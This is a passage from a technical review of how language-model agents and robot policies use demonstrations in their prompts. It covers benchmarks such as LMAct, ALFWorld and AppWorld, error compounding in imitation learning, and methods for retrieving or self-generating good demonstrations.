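Later in 2023, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to control a simulated four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints (*Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models*). They first trained an ordinary controller by reinforcement learning and recorded the robot walking with it. The prompt described the robot and the task and listed 50 pairs of sensor readings and joint positions from that recording. GPT-4 then produced the next position for each joint. Language models tend to handle decimals and negative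 numbers poorly, so the researchers rescaled all the values to whole numbers from 0 to 200.

The robot walked, even on uneven ground, where it nearly fell but recovered. Of the six models tested, only GPT-4 got the robot to walk, and the gait was worse than that of many trained controllers. The simulator also had to pause while the model computed.

Each new pair pushed the oldest one out of the prompt. At ten decisions a second, the controller's 50 pairs were all gone after five seconds. The trials lasted ten seconds, so for the second half of each one GPT-4 was continuing from its own earlier decisions. Given the same sensor readings, GPT-4 and the controller chose noticeably different joint positions.

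Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt. When they left out the sensor readings and kept only the sequence of joint positions, the robot failed to walk. Although walking is a repeating pattern, the order of the steps was not enough for GPT-4 to continue it, and the prompt also had to show which readings went with which actions. Without the written description the robot hardly ever walked, and longer histories worked better than short ones. Each condition had only five trials, so small differences between them mean little, but the failure without sensor readings is to be expected, because the robot then can't detect that it is tipping over.

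### Hundreds of expert episodes

By late 2024, some models could read a million tokens at once, enough for hundreds of episodes. In LMAct, a Google DeepMind benchmark that first appeared in December 2024, Ruoss and colleagues tested the expectation that a few hundred demonstrations would clarify a task that a handful leaves ambiguous. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and the Gemini 1.5 models. The prompts contained between 0 and 512 expert episodes of up to 100 steps each, depending on how many fit in the context window.

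Each setting was tested on 100 episodes with new starting positions. If a model gave an illegal action, the program usually picked a random legal one and carried on. The models never saw rewards.

| Task | Expert | Effect of adding demonstrations | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | perfect play by search | o1-mini and o1-preview improved up to 256 episodes | expert level |
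| Chess against a weakened Stockfish | Stockfish at full strength | little | lost most games |
| Small crosswords | the solution, word by word | little for most models, and two got worse | o1-preview and o1 solved most |
| Grid world | shortest path | Gemini models improved with coordinates, but most models got worse with a grid drawn in characters | near perfect |
| Running simulated cheetah | trained controller | one or two helped, more hurt | about half the expert's score |
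| Atari game Phoenix | trained controller | one helped slightly, more did not | no better than random play |

In most cases the number of demonstrations made hardly any difference. Good scores often came from models that already did well without demonstrations, such as o1 in the grid world. There were exceptions, and the steady improvement of the Gemini models over very long prompts shows that many-shot prompting can work. But a model that played a game poorly without demonstrations seldom learned to play it well from hundreds of expert episodes.

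One possible reason is that a chess demonstration contains only the move Stockfish chose, not the many positions it examined before choosing. A model can read a hundred strong games without seeing any of the search that produced the moves. In the grid world, by contrast, the rule behind each move is easy to infer from the positions.

The cheetah task is the clearest case of a model learning something from an example. Each observation is 17 numbers for positions and speeds, and each action is 6 numbers. Nearly all the models produced legal actions even without a demonstration, because they could see the format in the record of their own episode. Their scores still rose with one demonstration, so it must have taught them more than the format. It's not clear whether they learned the expert's mapping from observations to actions or just the rhythm of a run, because Ruoss and colleagues did not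 repeat the test with the observations removed, as was done in the walking experiment.

Asking the models to reason before acting made them much worse at this task. With one demonstration, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 18.0 when it answered directly and 1.3 when it had to reason first. GPT-4o fell from 11.0 to 0.7. In tic-tac-toe, though, reasoning usually helped. There is less to say in words about 17 decimals than about a threat on a tic-tac-toe board, so a model may do better by just continuing the pattern.

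Ruoss and colleagues call the decline with more demonstrations "in-context interference" and do not identify its cause. Most of the time, the models still gave legal actions but chose worse ones. The exception was o1-preview in the grid world, where almost every action it gave was illegal when it had coordinates and two or more demonstrations, so extra examples can even make a model stop following the output format.

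### What the replay test rules out

A model might do badly in LMAct simply because it can't find its place in the prompt or copy an action in the right format. To check this, Ruoss and colleagues put one episode in the prompt and then replayed the same episode for the model. At each step they showed the next recorded observation, whatever the model had answered, and counted how often the model's action matched the expert's. Most models did well on all six tasks. The main exception was o1-mini, which failed in most settings, and o1-preview also struggled with the cheetah task.

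The models that passed the test could read the layout, find the matching step and reproduce its action. They still lost at chess with the same kind of prompt, so their difficulty was in acting from positions the expert had not been in.

The test is easy in two ways, though. It used a single episode, so it doesn't show that a model can find the relevant step among 500. A model could also pass without using the observations, for example by copying the seventh action on the seventh step. Such copying requires only the format and the order of the steps, not the meaning of the actions or the mapping.

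### Networks that learn to use a demonstration

Networks trained specifically to follow demonstrations make better use of them. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on up to 2,000 drawing tasks. At test time, the policy received one demonstration of a new drawing and had to reproduce the drawing on a board at a different angle.

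The researchers looked at the network's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt affects the output. As the network drew, its attention moved along the demonstration in step. When they reset the canvas to an earlier state halfway through, the attention jumped back to the matching part of the demonstration and moved forward again from there. The network used the current image to look up its place in the demonstration, and the demonstrated actions to decide what to do next. Removing the images from the prompt broke this lookup, and removing the actions made the drawings less accurate.

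This is more flexible than copying by position, which would have continued drawing from the wrong place. The ability to follow new drawings appeared only after training on many different tasks, and errors kept falling until the number of tasks reached about 1,000.

On three sweater-folding tasks, the policy sometimes made a neat fold in the wrong place. When the demonstration showed the bottom being folded up, the policy folded it up in 15 of 25 attempts, while a similar policy given a written instruction did so in all 25. Patel and colleagues conclude that the policy had trouble identifying the task, since it could carry out the folds well.

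A general language model may not have had such training, and it usually gets the whole demonstration once, at the start of the prompt. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) points out that a robot agent then makes tens to hundreds of decisions, so it matters which part of the demonstration the model sees and when. Showing each part when it is relevant would leave the model less to look up.

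A prompt can also help with control without showing an expert. In *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (November 2026), Smith, Andrews and colleagues trained a small transformer to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. The masses and the length of the pole varied, and the network wasn't told them. Its prompt showed only how the cart and pole moved with the motor off. That motion depends on the masses and the length, so the network can use it to work out how hard to push. Given 50 steps of this motion, the network balanced 86% of new systems within its training range.

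Shortening the prompt shows how much of this came from training. An early version of the network balanced no systems with a single step of context and improved as the context grew. After more training, it balanced some systems even with a single step, which is too little to determine three unknown quantities. Smith and colleagues conclude that it had memorised a default behaviour. A fixed controller designed for the average system balanced 78% of the same test systems, which makes the network's 86% less impressive. The context mattered more for lighter, shorter poles outside the training range, where the fixed controller balanced none.

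The same reasoning applies to LMAct. A model whose score stays flat from 0 to 256 demonstrations is probably using a default strategy from its training, whether that strategy is good, as with o1 on crosswords, or bad, as with chess.

### Separate demonstrations for commands and tasks

A demonstration can show a model what each command does and when to use it, and RoboDawn, a robot interface from September 2026, separates the two. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) use it to control robots with general models that accept images as well as text. The model can move a gripper a certain distance along an axis, rotate it by an angle, or open and close it, and planning software works out the joint movements. The prompt always includes a primer that illustrates what each basic command does. Demonstrations of a whole task are optional and show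 when to use the commands and in what order.

The researchers can't paste a recorded robot trajectory into the prompt, because it consists of continuous joint movements that the model can't issue. They reduce the recording to a series of gripper positions and rewrite it as commands. Each step also includes the robot's state, the measured effect of the commands and a short reason for them, and the more important steps include camera images. Another model writes the reasons afterwards from the recording. They fill in some of what a list of chess moves leaves out, but they are reconstructions and may not be what produced the movements.

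On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 47.0% of episodes with the primer alone and 44.0% without it. Guo and colleagues call the 47.0% result zero-shot, meaning the model saw no demonstration of the task. Adding one demonstration of the whole task raised the completion rate to 62.2%. For GPT-6 Astra, adding a demonstration raised the rate from 53.2% to 73.6% on RoboTwin 2.0 and from 35.67% to 47.17% on the RoboDojo benchmark.

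The primer may have contributed so little because commands like "move" and "rotate" are nearly self-explanatory. The whole-task demonstration contributed much more, but it contains the order of the steps, the reasons, the images and more examples of the commands, so it's hard to tell which of these helped. Demonstrations also suit this test better than LMAct's chess, because the example comes from the same task in a tidier scene. The order of steps carries over, and the model mostly has to adjust distances.

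*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* cites an experiment in which a single demonstration didn't improve overall performance when a language model controlled the robot directly.

Guo and colleagues also varied the number of task demonstrations for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Task demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.0% |
| 1 | 62.2% |
| 2 | 63.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% |
| 8 | 62.7% |

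Nearly all the benefit came from the first demonstration. The main RoboTwin test used about 500 episodes per setting, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, and neither the small rise up to four demonstrations nor the dip at eight is reliable. This model gains much more from its first demonstration than the 2024 models did in most of LMAct's tasks, but its performance levels off just as early. Eight demonstrations are far fewer than 512, and a current model might still improve with hundreds on a task where, as in the grid world, the expert's rule can be inferred from the examples.

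## Why the quality of demonstrations matters

Most of the benefit of demonstrations tends to come from the first one or two, so a designer has to choose them well. Good demonstrations come from the same task or one with the same kind of solution, and their actions are close to optimal. They also cover the situations the model will meet, including those an expert rarely gets into.

A demonstration can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if G is in the bottom-left corner of the small maze, a recording from a maze with G in another corner is irrelevant, and copying it leads the agent away from the goal. A recording in which the agent circles the room before reaching G is relevant, but its actions are poor. A recording of the shortest route from the top-left corner has perfect actions but poor coverage, because it doesn't show what to do from the bottom right.

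### Optimal and random play

To measure how much the demonstrated actions matter, researchers need a task whose best policy they can compute. Zhang and colleagues designed such a task, about energy management, for *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, in which they fine-tune a language model on optimal play. A system has ten energy levels, from 0 to 9. At each step the model can work, which earns more reward at higher levels but may use up a level, or charge, which slightly reduces its total reward but may add a level. The chance that the level changes is fixed within a task and differs between tasks.

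An episode lasts 5, 10 or 15 steps, and the researchers compute the best policy backwards. On the last step it is always best to work, because leftover energy is worth nothing. They use that to find the best action on the step before, and so on back to the start.

The score is the optimality gap, the share of the best possible reward that a policy fails to collect. If the best policy earns 4 and the model earns 3.4, the gap is 15%. The language model was Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Each prompt contained two demonstrations, and the researchers averaged the gap over 100 test tasks.

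| Policy | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions, no language model | 57.6% | 49.6% | 46.4% |
| Prompting alone, optimal demonstrations | 15.9% | 31.1% | 43.2% |
| Fine-tuned, random demonstrations | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Fine-tuned, optimal demonstrations | 3–5% | about 15% | about 15% |

With random demonstrations, the fine-tuned model had a gap of about 20% regardless of episode length. Optimal demonstrations helped less in longer episodes, so their advantage over random ones shrank from more than 15 points to about 5.

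The fine-tuned model can't have been simply copying the random demonstrations, since random play loses about half the reward. It had learned a decent policy in training and partly fell back on it. But the demonstrated actions still affected its choices. The tasks differ only in the chance that the energy level changes, and a random trajectory reveals that chance roughly as well as an optimal one. If the model had used the demonstrations only to estimate this chance, random ones should have worked nearly as well. Another possible explanation is that random trajectories were unfamiliar input, because the model had seen only optimal ones during fine-tuning. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

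Prompting alone did reasonably well in short episodes and badly in long ones. At 15 steps, the original model with two optimal demonstrations barely beat random play, while fine-tuning on 3,200 tasks cut its gap to optimal play to about a third. At 5 steps, the original model with optimal demonstrations did slightly better than the fine-tuned model with random ones, so good demonstrations helped about as much as fine-tuning at that length. Llama-2-7B is far weaker than current models, so its scores are weak evidence of what prompting alone can do in 2026. Zhang and colleagues also compared good and bad demonstrations only on the fine-tuned model.

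Bad actions should do more damage when only competent play reveals what the task is. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on a version of Dark Room, the grid with a hidden goal, where the agent earns a reward only by staying on the goal cell. Given expert demonstrations, the fine-tuned model earned about 87 points on goals it had not been trained on, compared with the expert's 92. Random play earned almost nothing, so a random demonstration would seldom show where the goal is.

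### What one attention layer does with examples

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theory of how a model uses examples. The theory describes a single layer of linear attention, a much simpler network than a language model. Linear attention leaves out a step that lets ordinary attention concentrate on a few parts of the context.

The layer's job is to predict action values. The value of an action is the total reward that follows if the agent takes it now and plays optimally from then on. The theory describes each combination of state and action by a list of d numbers, x, and assumes that its value y is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights differ from task to task and the layer has to infer them from M examples in the prompt. After training, its prediction for a new combination x_q is

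predicted value = x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ

The layer multiplies each example's x by its value, averages the products, corrects for how widely the x's are spread (Γ), and applies the result to the new case.

With only one number per action, and with Γ about 1, the sum is easy to do by hand. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x and the prompt has these four examples:

| x | y | x times y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
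| −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1.5 | −3 | 4.5 |

The products add up to 9, and dividing by 4 gives an estimated weight of 2.25, which is close to the true weight of 2. If the agent must choose between an action with x = 1 and one with x = −1, the layer predicts values of 2.25 and −2.25, so the agent correctly picks the first.

Now suppose the last value has the wrong sign, so the prompt gives 3 instead of −3. The products become 2, 2, 0.5 and −4.5, which add up to 0. The estimated weight is therefore 0, both actions get a predicted value of 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer either one, even though the other three examples are correct.

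The harm depends on which example is wrong. If the third value has the wrong sign instead, the estimated weight is 2, and the agent still makes the right choice. The last example does so much damage because its x is the largest, and in this formula an example's influence grows with the square of x.

The theory also gives a bound on the error. When all the values in the prompt are correct, the expected squared error of a prediction is at most

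(d + 1) tr(Λ) / M + (1 + 2d + d²κ) tr(Λ) / N²

Here Λ describes how the x's vary, tr(Λ) is their total variance, κ measures how uneven that variance is across directions, and N is the number of examples in each training sequence. In one dimension with a variance of 1, the expression becomes 2/M + 4/N². Increasing the number of examples in the prompt, M, from 4 to 40 cuts the first term from 0.5 to 0.05. More examples in the prompt can't reduce the second term, which depends on the length of the training sequences.

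This bound doesn't depend on the quality of the examples, because the theory assumes that every value is correct, not that the actions were good. A bad action with its true, low value is as informative as a good one, so the examples could come from random exploration. But real prompts don't always give true values. Those in the energy task listed only the immediate reward of each step, and if a random player makes mistakes after an action, the later rewards understate that action's value.

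A full language model may be less fragile than the single layer. It has many layers with non-linear steps between them, so it can compare the examples with one another and give less weight to one that doesn't fit. It can also use what it learned in training, which is probably why random labels did so little harm when Min and colleagues asked models to classify reviews. The linear layer had no such knowledge, and because its training examples were always correct, it never learned to discount a bad one. But a language model could be more fragile if it relies mostly on the example most similar to the current situation, because one bad example could then outweigh any number of good ones.

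### How errors compound

The bound above covers a single prediction, but an agent has to make many in a row. Zhang and colleagues extend it to a whole episode, and the extended bound contains a factor for the mismatch between the situations in the examples and those the agent encounters. When the mismatch is large, the bound guarantees little, even if the examples are excellent.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this mismatch arises. When a program labels photographs, a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. But if a program imitating a driver steers slightly too far to the left, it next sees the road from a position the driver was never in. Its examples help less there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in its examples.

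Suppose an agent has a 2% chance at each step of leaving the situations the demonstrations cover. Its chance of staying within them for a whole 50-step episode is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it never finds its way back, it spends about 19 of the 50 steps outside on average. If it always recovered at once, it would spend only about one step outside.

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on this loss, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states in a simple form. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner gets the expert's action wrong with probability ε at each state, the learner loses at most about min{H, εH²} over an episode of H steps. With ε = 0.02 and H = 50, εH² is 50, which is all the reward available. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake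 can spoil. Doubling the length of the episode therefore quadruples the possible loss, up to the total reward available.

This is a worst case, and later work has found that the risk depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors compound less when states and actions are discrete, as in a board game. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) showed that the right training objective can remove the penalty for long episodes in such settings. Errors can grow much faster in continuous control. For example, if a balanced pole tilts by a tenth of a degree and the tilt grows by 10% at every step, it reaches nearly 12 degrees after 50 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some problems the error grows exponentially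 with episode length, and that longer demonstrations don't help.

These results are for networks trained on demonstrations, and a prompted language model differs from them in two ways. First, it has knowledge that the demonstrations don't contain, so it may still act sensibly in a situation they don't cover. That makes the 36% figure too pessimistic for a household task and perhaps about right for a walking robot. Second, the model's own mistakes go into the prompt as interaction history, in the same format as the demonstrations, so it can continue them as it would any other pattern.

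The replay test in LMAct could not reveal this problem, because a wrong answer there never changed what the model saw next.

One remedy is to show the learner what to do after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, train the learner in the situations that its own actions produce, where an expert supplies the right action. Other researchers add noise while recording the expert, so that the recording shows how to recover. The equivalent in a prompt is a demonstration that contains a mistake and a recovery. Its actions are slightly worse than those of a flawless demonstration, but it covers more situations.

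Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, treat these two properties separately. They train transformers to adapt to new tasks from their context, and they find that a transformer trained to predict recorded actions copies the weaknesses of whoever took them. When the data come from random play, training it to estimate the value of each action from the recorded rewards works much better, but this doesn't make up for missing situations. One part of their bound on the loss grows with the square root of a coverage number L, which is large when the data rarely include something the best policy needs. If the rarest necessary situation becomes four times rarer, that part of the bound doubles, however good or bad the recorded actions are.

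### Examples from the wrong task

The most drastic results concern relevance and come from a test of ReAct, the prompting method that mixes written thoughts with actions. ALFWorld, the household text game, has six types of task: putting an object somewhere, putting two objects there, and cleaning, heating, cooling or examining an object. In the original ReAct prompts, both demonstrations always showed the same type of task as the test, but with different objects.

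*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* tested what happens without this match. The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added more models and a shopping environment. The table gives the share of ALFWorld tasks completed, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
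|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same type (standard ReAct) | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| Two of another type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| One of each of the six types | 32.0% | too long | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Same type, objects renamed with synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

With two demonstrations of another type, every model's success rate fell below 7%, and an older version of GPT-4 completed no tasks. The types share up to 80% of their actions, so a person who had watched someone heat an egg could easily put a mug on a shelf. Adding irrelevant demonstrations did little harm if a relevant one was also included, as the row with all six types shows. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models retrieved and adapted a similar example and reasoned very little about the task.

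A more mundane explanation for part of the collapse is that the models may not have known the command they needed. The standard prompt has one line of instruction followed by the demonstrations, and no list of commands. When the test task was to heat something, the researchers used demonstrations of putting something somewhere, which didn't show the game's command for heating. One more line of instruction could supply it.

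Two further tests suggest that syntax is only part of what models take from demonstrations. When GPT-3.5 Instruct saw demonstrations of putting one object somewhere and had to put two there, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%, even though the second object needs the same commands as the first. When the demonstrations showed heating an object, which also includes picking it up and putting it down, and the task was only to put an object somewhere, its success rate fell from 18% to 0%. The models of 2023 and early 2024 seem to have followed the sequence of the examples closely and had trouble repeating it or leaving out a part.

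The written thoughts mattered less. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better when the researchers gathered all the thoughts in a demonstration into one at the start, and GPT-4 reached 70% with no thoughts. Replacing the thoughts with an empty phrase about taking a deep breath made little consistent difference to the GPT models, but Claude 3 Opus's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30%. So the conclusion that the content of the thoughts doesn't matter holds better for some models than for others.

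Other variations changed which situations the demonstrations covered. Bhambri and colleagues put two failed actions into each demonstration, along with the game's reply that nothing happens. GPT-4's success rate rose from 26.7% to 60% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 27.6% to 43.3%, while the other two models got slightly worse. Demonstrations that took the shortest route to the object, as if the expert already knew where it was, lowered the success rate of every model except GPT-4, which again did much better. These demonstrations contain optimal actions but no searching, which the models have to do. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60 tasks in each condition, so differences of about ten points are weak evidence.

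The shopping results are weaker evidence. Bhambri and colleagues picked shopping instructions at random, and every prompt they tried succeeded on 8% of them or less, compared with the 40% that Yao and colleagues had reported for another model. Bhambri and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the mismatch between examples and instructions, but they didn't test this directly.

### What has changed with newer models

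No one seems to have rerun this exact wrong-task test on the models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest repeats of ReAct in ALFWorld mostly ran into trouble with the output format. In Bhambri and colleagues' test, GPT-4o completed no tasks because it kept explaining why its last action had failed instead of giving a command. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 got stuck repeating commands that the game didn't recognise, though both did well with other planning methods. A more forgiving control interface might fix many of these failures.

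Qwen3-235B did not have this problem. Its results in the same study add up to 82 of 134 tasks completed (61%), with 96% on simple placing and 38% on cooling. The overall rate is only slightly higher than Claude 3 Opus's two years earlier.

Relevance still matters in newer agents. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) compared trajectories chosen to fit each task with one fixed trajectory. Agents given the chosen trajectories scored 20.8 points higher on reliability over repeated runs of a task and 23.2 points higher on robustness to variations of the task.

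The strongest current models no longer need the demonstration to match the test so closely, at least for tasks on a computer. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on websites and a desktop built for the study, using tasks with arbitrary rules, such as rewriting a draft notification in a particular letter case. The agent was given a video of someone applying the rule without stating it, and then had to apply the rule to new data.

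| Agent | Success on 110 computer tasks, rule shown by video | Success, rule given as text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.5% | 23.6% |

Without the rule, success was at most 8%, so the successful agents must have learned it from the context. The two leading agents could also apply a rule in an application that looked and worked differently from the one in the video. Weaker agents lost most of their success with videos when the situation differed from the recorded one, much as GPT-3.5 did in ALFWorld. The experiment shows that the leading models can apply a rule despite differences in objects and layout. But all of the videos showed the right rule, so it doesn't test whether a demonstration of the wrong rule would mislead them.

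The effect of wrong demonstrations is clearer in a trained robot policy. *Any2Act* (2026) describes a network that reads one demonstration and then controls a two-armed robot. The error in its predicted joint movements was about the same with any of five demonstrations of the right task, but 59% higher with a demonstration of another task. When the researchers gave the policy an instruction and a contradictory demonstration on the real robot, success fell to 23.7%. In two tasks where the order of steps is easy to confuse, the robot kept to the instructed order in only 14% and 32% of trials. The policy mostly followed the demonstration rather than the instruction, at least when they conflicted on the order of steps.

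### Similar examples with wrong actions

Relevance also makes bad actions in demonstrations more harmful. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store past runs and put the most similar ones into the prompt as demonstrations. The more closely a stored task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was right. An agent could copy an error, store the result, and copy it again later.

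One study tested three conditions that started from the same set of records. The first kept the set fixed, the second added every run, and the third added only runs that matched the known correct answer. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent | Fixed records | Every run stored | Only correct runs stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Planning a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
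| Detecting network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

Storing every run gave the first two agents more examples, often more similar to the current task, yet they did worse than with the small fixed set. Filtering out wrong runs more than doubled the health-records agent's success rate but did little for the network agent. In practice nobody has the correct answer to check against, and finding good demonstrations without it is a separate problem.

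Even a correct and similar example can mislead. *From Harm to Help*, a 2025 study of reasoning models, found that when an example shares much of its wording with the new question, models tend to treat the two as the same problem and copy intermediate steps or even the final answer.

 

Long prompts can also reduce accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answered the example's problem instead of their own. It also reports that accuracy fell once the prompt became long enough, even when the prompt was filled with repeated examples that perfectly matched the new problem.

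Qiu, Peng and Yang (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, altered the text of examples in sentiment, logic and arithmetic tasks while keeping every answer correct. Accuracy often dropped substantially, especially for small models and hard questions. None of these tasks involves a sequence of actions, so the size of the effect may differ for agents.

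## Finding and generating good demonstrations

A person can write two or three demonstrations by hand and use them for every task, as Yao and colleagues did for ReAct. With a larger collection of demonstrations, a program can search for those that suit each task.

### How retrieval works

In retrieval, a program picks trajectories from a stored pool and copies them into the prompt. It needs a way to compare a stored trajectory with the current task. Most systems use an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

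similarity(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the task "heat an egg" had the embedding (1, 0). A stored run of heating a potato, with embedding (0.8, 0.6), would get a similarity score of 0.8, and a run of reading a book, with embedding (0, 1), would score 0. The program ranks all the stored runs by this score and takes the top few.

Retrieval normally compares only the task descriptions, because the new task has no solution yet, so it can pick a trajectory whose task sounds similar but needs different steps. Ranking each trajectory separately can also leave part of the task uncovered. If the task is to find a song and email it to a friend, the two closest matches may both be about songs. Set selection avoids this by choosing trajectories that together cover as much of the task description as possible.

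The program can choose demonstrations once per task or again at every step. *DICE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) chooses at every step. It argues that a demonstration mixes knowledge that carries over to the new task with incidental details that can mislead the model. A small language model therefore summarises the transferable knowledge in each demonstration and the knowledge that the current situation seems to call for, and the program picks the closest match. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this raised ReAct's success rate on the household game ALFWorld from 57.5% to 67.9%. The comparison was with ReAct's usual method, so part of the gain may come from having a pool of demonstrations to choose from, rather than from how *DICE* chooses.

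Searching a whole pool of demonstrations at every step is slow and returns many irrelevant examples. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) describes a program for agents that operate graphical interfaces. It selects a few trajectories at the start of the task, then searches only those for single steps. When the agent reports an error, the program switches to a separate store of examples in which an agent recovered from an error, which ordinary expert runs seldom show.

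The last constraint is length, because a model rereads its prompt before every action and a long demonstration costs money at every step. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* measured this on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents run errands in simulated apps for email, payments and music. Each extra trajectory added around 100,000 tokens per task. A cheaper alternative was to show snippets of trajectories. The program used the agent's latest thought to find up to two similar thoughts in the pool, and showed each one with its action, the result and the following step. The snippets went at the end of the prompt and were removed after one decision. They generally helped, but they added nothing when the prompt already had two well-chosen full trajectories.

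### Storing the agent's own successes

Expert trajectories are expensive to collect. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, let the agent fill the pool itself:

1. Put a few human-written trajectories into the pool (between 4 and 18, depending on the benchmark).
2. Give the agent a training task. It retrieves similar trajectories and makes one attempt.
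3. If the attempt succeeds, add its trajectory to the pool. Otherwise throw it away.
4. After the last training task, freeze the pool and test the agent on new tasks.

The agent retrieves trajectories at every step, and from the second step on it searches using its latest reasoning rather than its latest observation. Reasoning is ordinary prose, so a general-purpose embedding can compare it across situations, while observations come in whatever format the environment uses. The program shows the agent only a window of up to five steps around the most similar moment in each matching trajectory.

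Sarukkai and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on ALFWorld, Wordcraft and InterCode-SQL. In Wordcraft, the agent combines elements to make new ones, and in InterCode-SQL, it queries a database to answer a question. The table shows success rates on the test tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Pool | ALFWorld | Wordcraft | InterCode-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written trajectories only | 73% | 55% | 75% |
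| Plus the agent's own successes | 89% | 64% | 79% |
| Plus replacing the worst pools | 91% | 64% | 78% |
| Plus keeping the best trajectory per task | 90% | 72% | 81% |
| Plus both refinements | 93% | 69% | 82% |

The improvement on ALFWorld is about as large as the gain from switching to the bigger model GPT-4o, which reached 88% with only the human-written trajectories. Giving the original agent two or three attempts at each test task and counting any success produces a similar gain, but extra attempts are only useful if somebody can tell which one worked, whereas the stored trajectories help on the first try. Most of the benefit came early, with the agent reaching 84% after 100 training tasks and needing 3,400 more to reach 89%.

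Keeping only successful runs filters the pool without anybody having to judge individual actions. A failed run may contain many good steps, but the program would have to identify them, and Sarukkai and colleagues left that problem for later work. The filter is crude, because a run can succeed despite bad decisions, which then go into the pool along with the good ones. Tasks the agent never solves also contribute no examples, which may be why the human-written trajectories mattered so much on Wordcraft. An agent that started there with an empty pool kept improving, but even after 4,000 training tasks it had not caught up with one that started with a handful of human-written trajectories.

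The two refinements in the table aim to improve the quality of the pool. Pools built by the same procedure varied noticeably in quality, because early trajectories influence later ones. The researchers therefore grew five pools in parallel. After 10 tasks, 20 tasks, 40 tasks and so on, they replaced the worst pool with a copy of the best, judged by recent success.

The other refinement scores each trajectory τ by what happened when the agent saw it:

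Q(τ) = Σ oᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if the agent solved task i and 0 if it didn't, and fᵢ is the number of times it retrieved τ during that task. If the agent retrieved a trajectory five times in tasks it solved and five times in tasks it failed, the trajectory's score is 5/10, or 0.5. For each training task, the final pool keeps only the highest-scoring successful trajectory from the five pools.

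This score measures only association, so a trajectory that happens to match easy tasks will score well even if it doesn't help. Selecting trajectories by this score still worked better than replacing whole pools on Wordcraft and InterCode-SQL. Both refinements increase the computation needed to build the pool fivefold but add none when it is used. The stored trajectories were also good training data. GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on them did slightly better than the prompted agent on ALFWorld and Wordcraft and slightly worse on InterCode-SQL.

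### Going back to the failed tasks

Sarukkai and colleagues' agent gets one attempt at each training task, while the annotation method in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* retries failed tasks. AppWorld has 147 development tasks, each with tests that check whether the agent made the required changes and no others. It lacks solutions in a form that an agent could imitate.

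In each round, GPT-4o attempts every unsolved task, using the trajectory of the most similar solved task as a demonstration. If the tests pass, the new trajectory joins the pool of demonstrations. Later attempts can then use a more similar demonstration, so retrying can help by more than chance. The method solved 141 of the 147 tasks, or about 96%.

The researchers then compared ways of choosing demonstrations from the pool on 168 new tasks. The last column counts only tasks that the agent solved on repeated runs.

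| Demonstrations for GPT-4o | Tasks solved | Solved reliably |
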